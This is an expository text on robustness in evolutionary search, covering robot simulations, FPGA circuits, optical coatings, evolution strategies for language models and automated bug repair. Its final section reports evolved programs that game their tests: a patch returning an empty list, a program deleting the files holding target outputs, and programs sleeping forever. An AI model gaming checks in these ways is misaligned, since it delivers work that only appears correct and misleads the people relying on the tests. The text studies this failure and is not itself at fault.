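For example, one controller evolved without noise always turned through exactly 90 degrees in simulation and circled the arena indefinitely, earning a high score. The real robot never turned through exactly the same angle twice, so it couldn't keep to this path. Its controller didn't respond to objects on one side, and the robot hit them.

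Without noise, the searches also tended to produce controllers that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. Two trials often miss this. Suppose a brittle controller scores 1 from half of all starting positions and 0 from the rest, while a steady one always scores 0.7. The brittle controller has a 25% chance of scoring 1 in both trials and so beating the steady one on both average and worst-case fitness. With eight trials, its chance of winning falls to 14% on average fitness and 0.4% on worst-case fitness, but testing each controller takes four times as much computation.

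### How a controller can depend on too much noise

A light seeker evolved with double noise had the worst match between simulation and reality in the study, 2 out of 10. It scored 7 for its behavior in simulation, but the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

This controller used one light sensor on each side, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, light only just reached both sensors. The network divided sensor readings into bands, and the true readings never put both sensors above the lowest band at once, so the robot stayed where it was. In the simulation, extra noise occasionally lifted both readings into a higher band together, and the robot moved forward.

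Doubling the noise can make such a coincidence much more common. Suppose each sensor's true reading is two standard deviations of the real noise below the next band, and the two sensors have independent noise. The real noise lifts one sensor's reading over the boundary 2.3% of the time and both at once 0.05% of the time. With double the noise, the boundary is only one standard deviation away, and these figures rise to 16% and 2.5%. The network gets new readings ten times per second, or 200 times in a trial. Both sensors would cross the boundary together about five times per trial in the simulation, but only about once in ten trials on the real robot.

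Too much noise also makes selection less reliable. The same controller may get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations, so a poor controller can survive by luck.

Adding more noise than the real robot has is therefore not a safe way to cover errors in a simulation. Jakobi and colleagues had hoped that some extra noise would blur the simulation's inaccuracies, but they call their evidence for this inconclusive. Many controllers did transfer well to the real robot, although the simulation left out differences between individual sensors and the exact shape of the noise.

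Another way to deal with inaccuracies in a simulation is to finish the search on the real robot. Nolfi and colleagues had evolved Khepera controllers in a simulation based on sampled sensor readings. These controllers transferred badly, but a few more generations on the robot produced robust ones. This works only if the robot is available and can survive the trials.

### Randomizing what the controller should not depend on

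The 1995 experiments used a detailed simulation of the Khepera, which was probably much easier to simulate than most robots. A faithful simulation of a more complicated robot could be so slow, or take so long to design, that it would lose its advantage over testing on the real machine. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a different way of building simulations and set out conditions under which controllers evolved in them would work on real robots.

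His minimal simulations model only the features that the robot needs for its task, such as how a sensor reading falls with distance from a wall. The simulation can leave out other features or give them random values that differ from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of these values may do well in one trial but will probably fail in the next. The features needed for the task also vary slightly, because the simulation won't reproduce them exactly.

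This could also have prevented the failure of the jittering light seeker. In the 1995 experiments, the noise was random but its strength was the same in every trial, so the controller could depend on it. If the strength had varied between trials, the robot would have stalled whenever the noise was weak and scored poorly. Random errors in how far the wheels turn would have stopped the obstacle avoider from repeating its 90-degree turns.

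The method still depends on the designer's choice of core features. If the simulation wrongly assumes that both wheels have the same diameter, and no trial varies this, evolution can produce a controller that works only when the diameters are equal. Too much randomization can also make the task impossible. If the light readings no longer reliably show where the lamp is, no controller can find it, and selection has little basis for favoring one controller over another.

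### The tone discriminator

Testing every candidate on real hardware avoids simulation errors, but the hardware can have its own peculiarities. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells software can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at about 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

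The chip had 4,096 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell computed and how it connected to its four neighbors. The circuit had no clock or off-chip components to time the tones. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, and the periods of the tones were about 100,000 times longer.

Each search step tested 50 circuits on the chip. Every circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in a new random order, and its fitness was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Small improvements therefore raised a circuit's fitness. Earlier attempts that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 had failed.

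The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 2,800 generations, the only remaining fault was a rapid flicker during the 10 kHz tone. The last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, he fixed the outputs of cells to constant values one after another and kept each change only if it did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so according to the chip's wiring diagram they should have had no effect. Fixing most of them caused stray pulses or small delays, but fixing one severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its output.

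The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and they seem to fine-tune the delays. How the circuit measures the tones is less clear. The input is a square wave, and the circuit is inactive during each high pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate small chips reproduced this behavior. A stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse might explain it.

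### Temperature and silicon

The circuit tolerated large changes in input frequency. The experiment used tones of 1.04 and 10.4 kHz. At about 31°C, the chip temperature at which the circuit had evolved, the output stayed at 0 volts for all tested frequencies below 1.6 kHz and at 5 volts for all those above 4.5 kHz.

The circuit was much less tolerant of changes in temperature. At 43°C, its output for the higher tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. The lowest frequency that gave a steady 5 volts must therefore have risen from 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz, increasing by a factor of at least 2.3 when the temperature rose by 12 degrees. The delay of an ordinary logic gate changes by only a few percent over such a range, so the circuit evidently relied on an effect that is much more sensitive to temperature. At 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone became unsteady.

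During the experiment, the chip's temperature had varied by about 5 degrees in each direction, and the circuit worked perfectly over this whole range. This was unplanned selection under perturbation, because a circuit that worked only at exactly 31°C would have lost fitness whenever the laboratory became warmer or cooler.

The position on the chip, by contrast, never varied. When Thompson moved the final population to another 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours at five seconds per test, restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back, its best circuit lost fitness, but another worked perfectly. The population's variety made it easy to adapt to either region, though its best circuit was adapted to only one. The circuit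 also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

Other evolved circuits also depended on the conditions in which they evolved. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits that evolved on FPGAs to switch their output on and off at a target frequency, but their frequencies changed with the temperature and the piece of silicon. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), a circuit evolved by the researcher Paul Layzell was supposed to oscillate by feeding its output back into itself, but it instead acted as a radio and passed the hum of a nearby computer to the measuring instrument. It would presumably stop producing the signal if someone switched off the computer.

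### Testing each circuit on several chips

Thompson planned to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate production batches. He would use heat pumps to hold the chips at different temperatures and would run them at different supply voltages. A circuit's score would depend on how well it worked under all these conditions. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would do badly on the others.

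Testing a circuit on ten chips in parallel takes no longer than testing it on one. Testing on one chip after another would lengthen the search from two to three weeks to 20 to 30 weeks, even if it needed no more generations.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, returned to the task of distinguishing 1 kHz from 10 kHz. Silva and Floriano, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, explain that robustness was an explicit goal this time. Miller and Hartmann, in *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, credit Thompson with showing that exposing circuits to varied environments can make them robust. They add that some of his robust circuits had a clock and still exploited glitches, brief unwanted pulses that human designers avoid. Selection for robustness therefore didn't limit evolution to conventional design methods.

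A clock helps because it provides a stable measure of time. The 1996 circuit could time a tone only by the behavior of its own components, which changed with temperature. To produce a robust circuit without a clock, the search would have to find components whose changes cancel out, or a timing effect that hardly depends on temperature.

Testing a circuit on ten chips, each at a single temperature and voltage, still covers only ten of the 150 combinations possible with five temperatures and three voltages. If one chip is always tested hot, a circuit that fails on that chip when it's cold can still get a perfect score. Changing the temperatures and voltages between generations would expose more of these failures. A fair final check also needs chips that the search never used.

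### The cost of evolving for chips that differ

A simulation by Miller and Hartmann illustrates how much harder the search can become. They evolved circuits that multiply two two-bit numbers, using gates that pass on one of two inputs. Each gate also added its own random offset, up to a set maximum, to its output. One set of offsets is like one imperfect chip, on which every gate is off by a particular amount.

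In one experiment, each circuit was scored on 15 sets of offsets, and the search stopped when a circuit got all 64 output bits right on every set. Without offsets, the search took about 2,000 generations on average. With offsets of up to 0.25, on a scale where an ideal signal is 0 or 1, it took more than 30,000. Each candidate also needed 15 tests instead of one, so the total number of tests can rise by a factor of about 225.

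The resulting circuits scored slightly below 64 on average when Miller and Hartmann tried new offsets. This is expected, because 15 tests can easily miss a rare failure. Circuits evolved with larger offsets were still more robust when the noise increased. They also tended to have fewer gates, probably because each extra gate adds another error.

In another experiment, the researchers chose one set of offsets for each search and kept it throughout, which is like evolving on a single chip. Some of the resulting circuits used only six gates, although seven appears to be the minimum with ideal gates of these types. These six-gate circuits must depend on the particular errors of their gates, and they would fail if all the offsets were zero. The noise was random in both experiments, but only changing the offsets during a search could penalize circuits that depended on a particular set.

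Noise during evolution may also help circuits survive faults. Miller and Hartmann tested this by forcing the outputs of some gates to 1. Small circuits evolved with noise showed no clear benefit, but larger ones that used all 30 available gates lost accuracy more gradually than circuits evolved without noise. To get circuits this large, however, they had to reward the use of more gates and accept some circuits that were not fully correct even without faults.

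### What changes and what stays fixed

Robot simulations and tests on several chips leave different things unchanged.

| Method | What varies between tests | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured noise in a robot simulation | Sensor and motor errors, the robot's starting direction | The simulation's equations, the strength of the noise, the arena |
| Minimal simulation | Whatever the controller should not depend on, and slight changes to the core features | The designer's choice of core features |
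| Several real chips | Silicon, temperature, supply voltage | The chip model and the two tones |

The designer of a minimal simulation must decide in advance what the controller may depend on, but real chips also differ in ways no one has identified. Thompson didn't know why the unconnected cells mattered or how the circuit timed a pulse, so a simulation based on his understanding would have left these effects out. Testing a circuit on several chips can still reveal that it relies on such an effect, as long as the effect differs among them.

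Simulations can vary things that would be slow or expensive to vary in a laboratory. A program can give a simulated robot a slightly different wheel size in each of a thousand trials, while a researcher with a physical robot would have to fit a thousand sets of wheels. Simulations can also test extreme conditions without damaging anything.

A more conventional remedy is to prevent evolution from using unusual physical effects, for instance by allowing only clocked digital logic. That would have ruled out Thompson's first circuit. But in *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) propose that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution might find better designs among them. Testing under varied conditions keeps those designs available and rejects only the ones that fail.

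### Evolved robots outdoors in 2026

On March 6, 2026, engineers at Northwestern University published a study of robots that evolved in simulation and then ran outdoors. The robots consist of half-meter legs that snap together, each with its own motor, battery and computer. An evolutionary search combined these legs into different bodies and tested each body in simulation. The team then built the best three-, four- and five-legged designs.

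Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* reports that these robots crossed gravel, grass, tree roots, leaves, sand, mud and uneven bricks without retraining. They could right themselves when flipped and keep moving after losing a leg. Sam Kriegman, who led the study, called them the first robots to go outdoors after evolving inside a computer. His group's earlier evolved robots could only walk across a table.

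The announcement gives efficient, versatile movement as the goal of the search, but it mentions no noise, varied terrain or missing legs during evolution. The outdoor tests show that the finished robots tolerate many changes, but not that selection under perturbation produced this tolerance. Some of it clearly comes from the modules, which the engineers designed. Whatever body the search finds, a detached leg can roll home by itself because it has its own motor, battery and computer. To measure what variation during evolution adds, the engineers could evolve one set of bodies on flat simulated ground and another on changing terrain, build both from the same modules, and run them over the same gravel and mud.

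## Optical coatings and neural network weights

An optical coating is a stack of thin transparent layers whose thicknesses determine which wavelengths of light it reflects. A computer can calculate exactly how a design will perform, but no factory makes every layer exactly as thick as specified, so manufacturing changes the solution itself. One way to allow for this is to average each design's score over the likely errors. The same averaging underlies evolution strategies, a search method that researchers now use to train large language models by scoring randomly altered copies of their weights.

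### Errors in layer thickness

If every layer of a filter comes out 1% too thick, its whole reflection pattern shifts to wavelengths about 1% longer. A filter designed to pass green light at 550 nm then passes light centered at about 555.5 nm. If it passes only wavelengths within 5 nm of that center, it blocks the 550 nm light.

Layers can also go wrong independently of one another. Highly dispersive mirrors, which delay some wavelengths more than others, typically have 70 to 120 layers, according to Laser Focus World's *Optical Design*. If each layer in a 100-layer mirror has a 95% chance of coming out within its tolerance, all 100 will do so only 0.6% of the time. A search that scores only the exact design therefore scores a mirror that the factory will almost never make.

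In *Robust design of multilayer optical coatings by means of evolutionary algorithms*, Wiesmann, Hammel and Bäck (1998) combined evolutionary search with the engineer Genichi Taguchi's advice to choose designs that perform consistently despite manufacturing variation, instead of relying only on tighter tolerances. They first worked out the consequences mathematically on a toy problem, then used the approach to design multilayer coatings of the kind found in optical filters.

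Later work tested the idea on real mirrors. Wallace's *Robust synthesis method improves dielectric-mirror design* describes how a research team made dispersive mirrors for wavelengths from 690 to 890 nm, using a conventional design method and one that accounted for thickness errors. The mirror from the second method was much less sensitive to those errors. This result supports including errors in the design goal, whichever search method the designer uses.

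### Average fitness as a smoothed score

Let f(x) be the score of a coating whose layer has thickness x. If the factory makes an error δ, the finished coating scores f(x + δ). The average score over many finished coatings is

F(x) = ∫ f(x + δ) p(δ) dδ

where p(δ) is the probability density of each error. If all errors between −r and r are equally likely, this becomes

F(x) = (1 / 2r) ∫ f(y) dy, taken from y = x − r to y = x + r

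Average fitness at x is therefore the mean height of the original score curve over a window of width 2r centered on x. Averaging smooths the curve. A spike narrower than the window becomes lower and wider, while a plateau wider than the window keeps its full height in the middle.

For a smooth curve and small errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the average is approximately

F(x) ≈ f(x) + (s² / 2) f″(x)

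At a peak, the second derivative f″ is negative, and a sharper bend makes it more negative. Of two equally high peaks, the one with twice the curvature loses twice as much to errors of the same size. Doubling the size of the errors quadruples the loss.

A simple example has two peaks that are far apart. The narrow one scores 1.0 within 0.1 of its center and 0 outside. The broad one scores 0.8 within 1.0 of its center. With uniform errors of up to 0.3, coatings designed for the center of the narrow peak score 0.33 on average, because only a third of them stay on it. Every coating designed for the center of the broad peak scores 0.8.

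For errors of up to r, where r is between 0.1 and 1, the center of the narrow peak has an average fitness of 0.1/r. This falls to 0.8 at r = 0.125, and the broad peak has the better average for any larger r. The broad peak has the better worst-case fitness once r exceeds 0.1, because some coatings aimed at the narrow peak then miss it and score 0. At r = 0.12, one in six of those coatings scores 0, but the narrow peak still has the higher average, 0.83.

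If the specification requires a score of 1.0, no coating made from the broad design will pass, whereas one in three made from the narrow design will, and inspectors can discard the rest. If the broad peak also reached 1.0, choosing the robust design would not lower the score. Wolfram's robust automata for the color task similarly stayed exact, but they lost their complexity.

### When mutations are the errors

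A population can move to a broad peak even if the fitness function ignores robustness, because mutation and recombination alter the candidates anyway. Piszcz and Soule (2006), in *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, showed this with formulas evolved to match the sine function. They added a formula with perfect fitness to the population. It had only 15 elements, none of them redundant, so most changes would damage it. They then ran the search for 5,000 generations.

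The researchers counted formulas with 15 elements as copies of the added one. When formulas were limited to three levels, these copies held 99.9% of the top 50 places. With a limit of 12 levels, their share fell to 45%. In further runs with two added formulas, much larger ones often took over, and some of these had lower fitness. By the last generation, the best formulas had about 400 elements on average.

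Piszcz and Soule inferred the large formulas' robustness from their size rather than measuring it directly. Their explanation is plausible, since junk code has the same effect in Ofria and colleagues' programs. But someone who runs the finished formula unaltered gains nothing from this robustness and may get a less accurate formula. A coating's buyer does benefit from a design that tolerates thickness errors, because every finished coating has them. Average fitness is a useful goal only if the errors used to calculate it resemble those that will affect the finished solution.

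### The cost of repeated sampling

A search usually can't calculate the average exactly, so it averages the scores of several randomly altered copies of each design. How many copies it needs depends on how close the designs' true averages are. In the two-peak example with errors of up to 0.3, five copies per design are plenty, because the narrow peak scores higher only if all five of its copies stay on the peak, which happens 0.4% of the time. With errors of up to 0.13, the true averages are 0.77 and 0.80, and it takes about 500 copies of each design to rank the two correctly 95% of the time. A search that considers 50,000 designs would then need 25 million evaluations.

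Spacing the errors more evenly reduces the number of evaluations needed. For the narrow peak with errors of up to 0.3, a search could take one error from each third of the range. The middle third runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so exactly one of the three copies stays on the peak, and three evaluations give the exact average. Latin hypercube sampling extends this idea to designs with many variables. Alternatively, as *A Novel Dual-Stage Evolutionary Algorithm for Finding Robust Solutions* notes, a search can fit a fast approximation to the scores it already has and average the approximation's values.

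In the 1990s, Shigeyoshi Tsutsui and Ashish Ghosh proposed a method that needs only one evaluation per design. It adds a random error to a design, scores the altered copy, and assigns that score to the unaltered design, which then reproduces. A single score is unreliable, but a population usually contains many similar designs, and each gets a different error.

If a population has 90 designs at the center of each peak and errors of up to 0.3, about 30 of the narrow designs score 1 and the other 60 score 0, while all the broad ones score 0.8. If a design's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score, the 90 narrow designs together get as many offspring as if each had scored its true average of 0.33. Selection across the population therefore averages over the errors without extra evaluations.

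This depends on how the search selects parents. If it keeps only the 30 highest-scoring designs, all of them will be lucky designs from the narrow peak, and the search will lose every design on the broad peak after one generation. As in Wolfram's color search, lucky survivors also go unnoticed unless they are retested.

### Performance and robustness as separate goals

Average fitness combines performance and robustness into one number, so it hides how much of one the search gave up for the other. Yaochu Jin and Bernhard Sendhoff treated them as two separate goals. They searched for the Pareto front, the set of designs for which neither performance nor robustness can improve without worsening the other. The following designs use the same kind of flat-topped peak as before, with errors of up to 0.3.

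| Design | Score without errors | Average score with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 within 0.1 of the center | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 within 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 within 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 within 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The first three designs are on the front, but the last isn't, because the design that scores 0.9 is better in both columns. For an engineer who needs a score of at least 0.9, the most robust design averages 0.60. Requiring a score of 1.0 would reduce that average to 0.33. If one design scored 1.0 both with and without errors, it would be the only design on the front, and there would be no trade-off.

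Some searches measure robustness by the variance of a design's score instead of its average. A useless design that always scores 0 has no variance, so it can appear on the front as one of the most robust designs.

*A Novel Dual-Stage Evolutionary Algorithm for Finding Robust Solutions* handles the two goals one after the other. In the first stage, the search ignores errors, stores the designs it tries with their scores, and uses this archive to locate a set number of peaks. In the second stage, it looks for the highest average fitness, using the peaks to guide its mutations. The reasoning is that small errors rarely turn a poor region into the best one, so a search should focus its time-consuming sampling near designs that already score well. The method did significantly better than five other algorithms on 18 test problems.

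The first stage could still miss the best region. If a problem has 50 narrow peaks that score 1.0 and one broad peak that scores 0.8, a list of the ten highest peaks won't include the broad one. The list has to be long enough to include peaks that score lower when there are no errors.

### Evolution strategies

A neural network computes its output using a long list of numbers called weights, which evolution strategies can adjust. Call the list θ. In the version that researchers use for language models, each step of the search works as follows:

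1. Draw N random lists ε₁, …, ε_N, each with one normally distributed number per weight.
2. Score each altered copy θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes.
3. Subtract the mean of all N scores from each copy's score and divide by their standard deviation. Call the result Zᵢ.
4. Replace θ with θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N), where α sets the size of the step.

The update moves the original weights toward copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below it, and no copy replaces the original.

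The update follows the slope of the smoothed score, F(θ) = ∫ f(y) p(y − θ) dy, where y is the altered weights and p is the bell curve of the random changes. Only p depends on θ, so differentiating F multiplies p inside the integral by (y − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The slope of F is therefore the average of f(θ + σε) × ε, divided by σ. Step 4 estimates this average from N copies. Standardizing the scores changes the length of the step but hardly affects its average direction.

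Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) pointed out this difference between climbing the original score and climbing the smoothed one in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. In one of their two-variable examples, the score rises along a path that gets narrower. With large random changes, the search stops partway, because farther along too many of the altered copies would fall off the path. In another, the top of a hill has a hole where the score is 0. With large changes, the search settles in the middle of the hole. The weights there get the lowest score, but most of their altered copies land on the high ground around the hole.

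They then compared controllers for a simulated walking humanoid, each a network with about 167,000 weights. One set came from an evolution strategy, one from a genetic algorithm that copied and mutated the best networks, and one from TRPO, which uses gradients and makes no random changes to the weights. All the controllers walked about equally well. The researchers made 1,000 altered copies of each and divided the median score of the copies by the score of the original.

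By this measure, the ten networks from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than those from either other method. The networks from the genetic algorithm were the least robust, even when tested with the much smaller changes that had occurred during their own evolution. Selecting the best mutants evidently does not have the same effect as maximizing the mutants' average performance. However, the test favored the evolution strategy because it used changes of the same size as those in the strategy's training.

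*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that with enough copies, evolution strategies gives the same result as estimating the slope from differences in score. This is compatible with the result from Lehman and colleagues, because the 2020 proof uses differences over the same large random changes, whereas Lehman and colleagues compared large changes with tiny ones.

### Language models trained with 30 copies

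Earlier researchers used 10,000 or more copies per step to train networks with a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with billions of weights using 30 copies per step. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table compares the percentage of problems these models solved to the best result from PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients.

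| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution strategy run. The results still cover only one kind of puzzle.

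It was unclear how 30 random changes could reveal how to adjust billions of weights. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tracked how many of the randomly changed copies scored better than the model they came from. Many did early in training, but the number later fell to zero or close to it. The model kept improving anyway. This happened with two language models of about seven billion weights and with a network of 60,000 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits.

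An example with two weights shows how this is possible. The score is 100 − (a − 1)² − b², so the starting weights, a = 0 and b = 0, score 99. The four copies in the table change a by 0.5 and b by 3 in either direction.

| Change in a | Change in b | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +3 | 90.75 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −3 | 90.75 | +1 |
| −0.5 | +3 | 88.75 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −3 | 88.75 | −1 |

Every copy scores far below 99 because changing b lowers the score so much. But it lowers each copy's score by the same amount, so the remaining differences show that a should increase. The changes in b cancel out in the weighted sum. With α = 1 and the changes as listed, the update raises a by 0.5 and leaves b unchanged, and the score rises to 99.75. A step of the same length toward one of the two best copies would mostly change b and lower the score to 98.91.

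Each random change to a network with billions of weights alters all of them, and the changes have almost the same total length. For seven billion weights, the lengths typically differ by less than 0.001%. Moving away from the current weights therefore worsens each copy by a similar amount. Dailey and colleagues tested 300 random directions at several sizes. The directions that did relatively well at small sizes also tended to do relatively well at large ones, even when every large change made the model worse.

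With 30 copies, the cancellation is far from complete. The researchers estimate that for every unit the weights move in a useful direction, they move about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Following a single copy would raise this to about 84,000. Averaging still reduces the harm. In the researchers' mathematical model, with their settings, the expected loss from the irrelevant movement in one update is 1/120 of the loss that a typical altered copy suffers. If the copies score 12 percentage points below the original on average, the irrelevant movement lowers the score by about 0.1 points per update, which a small gain in the useful direction can outweigh.

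The researchers also tried moving the model a short distance toward the best of the 30 copies, which improved it less than the full update did. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original but much less progress. A model's score fluctuates with very small changes in its weights, which hides the real differences between directions. The usual rule of keeping a copy only if it scores no lower than its parent would have stopped the search here. Cognizant AI Lab, which ran the study, warns in its summary, *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026), that rejecting worse candidates may discard useful information.

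### How much change a trained model tolerates

The language model became more sensitive to random changes even though it was trained on altered copies. Before training, random changes hardly affected its average score. After 500 steps on Sudoku puzzles, changes of the size used in training lowered the score by several standard deviations.

One reason is that the trained model solved more puzzles, so its score had further to fall. The update also rewards a high average score among the copies, not a small gap between that average and the original's score. In the two-weight example, both scores rise by 0.75 points, so the gap stays at 9.25. Finding out whether the evolution strategy made the language model more tolerant than another method would have requires comparing it with an equally accurate model trained by that method, as Lehman and colleagues did with walking controllers.

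Dailey and colleagues conclude that random movement can change a language model's weights dramatically without affecting its performance. They cite *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which found that the weights drift during training almost exactly as far as a random walk would take them. By the random-walk formula, the model in the Sudoku experiment ended up about twice as far from its starting point as each altered copy was from its original. But a single random change half that size clearly harms the model. It probably tolerated the longer drift because later updates corrected any damage, which doesn't happen when someone alters the finished weights.

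People do alter finished weights, for instance by rounding them to save memory or by pruning, which removes parts of the network. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models trained with reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks. Removing 20% of the channels in the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of the weights, made the models fail almost every task on a simulated shopping site. Even a small rise in the error rate matters in a long task. If the chance of a fatal mistake rises from 1% to 5% per action, the chance of success over 20 actions falls from 82% to 36%.

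Their remedy is to add random noise inside the network during training, with less noise where the network is more sensitive. The resulting models kept more of their performance under noise, pruning and rounding. But their formal definition of robustness compares each altered model with the average altered model instead of the original, so a model that fails equally badly after every change would meet it. How much performance remains after a change therefore matters more than whether the model meets the definition.

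The same perturbation can also affect some properties of a model more than others. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) measured how often harmful requests to a fine-tuned language model succeeded after random noise altered its weights. Doubling the noise raised the success rate from 10% to 25% on one measure and from 15% to 28% on another, but the rate stayed near 12% on a third. A gradient-free refinement lowered the rates by one or two percentage points when the weights were rounded to four bits.

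### From weight changes to input changes

Lehman and colleagues suggested that networks that tolerate changes to their weights might also tolerate other kinds of noise, but left the question open. Unlike a change to the weights, a change to the input can alter the correct answer, as in parity.

Even when the answer should stay the same, tolerance of weight changes may guarantee only a small tolerance of input changes. For example, if a network multiplies an input of 0.01 by a weight of 100, changing the weight by 1 changes the output by 0.01, and so does changing the input by just 0.0001. If we know only that the network tolerates weight changes of up to 1, we can be sure only that it tolerates input changes of up to 0.0001. If the weight and input were both 1, the same weight tolerance would guarantee tolerance of input changes of up to 1.

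*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) reports the closest direct test. They trained controllers for three simulated walking robots with ordinary PPO and with a modified version. At each step, the modified version finds the small weight change that does the most harm and trains the network to do well despite it. It uses gradients and optimizes worst-case rather than average fitness. Lee and Yoon then disturbed the robots in ways that neither version had trained for. The table gives the percentage of its undisturbed score that each controller kept.

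| Disturbance | Robot | Ordinary PPO | PPO with weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the actions | HalfCheetah | 31 | 76 |
| | Hopper | 46 | 61 |
| | Walker2d | 12 | 40 |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 80 | 95 |
| | Hopper | 48 | 100 |
| | Walker2d | 16 | 102 |
| Friction 12% lower | HalfCheetah | 101 | 100 |
| | Hopper | 51 | 78 |
| | Walker2d | 95 | 101 |

The controllers trained with weight changes also scored higher without disturbances on all three robots, so robustness did not reduce performance here. But these experiments disturb the robots' actions and physical properties, not the sensor readings the network receives as input. A heavier torso changes those readings only indirectly, by making the robot move differently.

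Lee and Yoon also offer a mathematical argument that tolerance of weight changes leads to tolerance of action changes. A small change in the weights changes the network's actions, so if small weight changes don't lower the score much, the resulting action changes shouldn't either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with the conditions it needs, including that every small change in the action can be produced by some change in the weights. Even under those conditions, the formula gives only an upper limit on the action changes that a controller tolerates, not a guaranteed minimum.

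Work on image generators suggests that tolerance of input changes and tolerance of weight changes overlap but are not the same. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method meant to stop image generators from exploiting flaws in the reward model, the network that scores their images. Small changes to the reward model's input also acted as changes to the generator's weights. Yet the method worked best when it perturbed both the input and the weights. Perturbing both would have brought no extra benefit if tolerance of one fully covered the other.

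## Programs and bug repairs that pass every test

Changing one weight of a neural network slightly usually has little effect on its output, but deleting one line of an ordinary program can remove a whole feature. If no test uses that feature, the damaged program still passes. GenProg, a system that evolves patches for faulty C programs, produced many such patches. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked 414 patches that GenProg's developers had reported as successful. Only 110 passed all the tests, and only five were correct. Better tests expose wrong patches, but the search may still fail to find a correct one.

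### How GenProg makes a patch

GenProg needs a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe the search roughly as follows:

1. Run the tests and record which parts of the program execute when it fails. Patches will change these parts.
2. Create a population of random patches. Each one deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.
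3. Apply each patch, run the tests, and score the patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes.
4. Pick patches at random, favoring those with high scores, then recombine and mutate them. Return to step 3 until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

Copying code from the same program is less limiting than it sounds, because programs are repetitive and often contain a correct version of the faulty logic elsewhere.

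In their collection of surprises from digital evolution, Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

This patch passes the check on every list, so testing more lists would not have exposed it. The check was incomplete because it did not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Comparing two related inputs would have caught the fault, since the patched program fails a test that adds one number to the input and requires the output to become one number longer.

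Some other loopholes in the collection didn't depend on the input either. One evolved program deleted the files that contained the target outputs, so the scoring function gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. In another project, the fitness function limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever. Researchers closed these loopholes by changing the fitness function or forbidding the behavior.

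### How many patches were correct

Qi and colleagues also examined patches from two related systems. RSRepair uses random search instead of evolution, and AE searches without randomness. The researchers counted a patch as correct only if it removed the defect. For the incorrect patches that passed every test, they wrote new tests that exposed the fault.

| System | Defects tried | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that passes every test | Defects with a correct patch |
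|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

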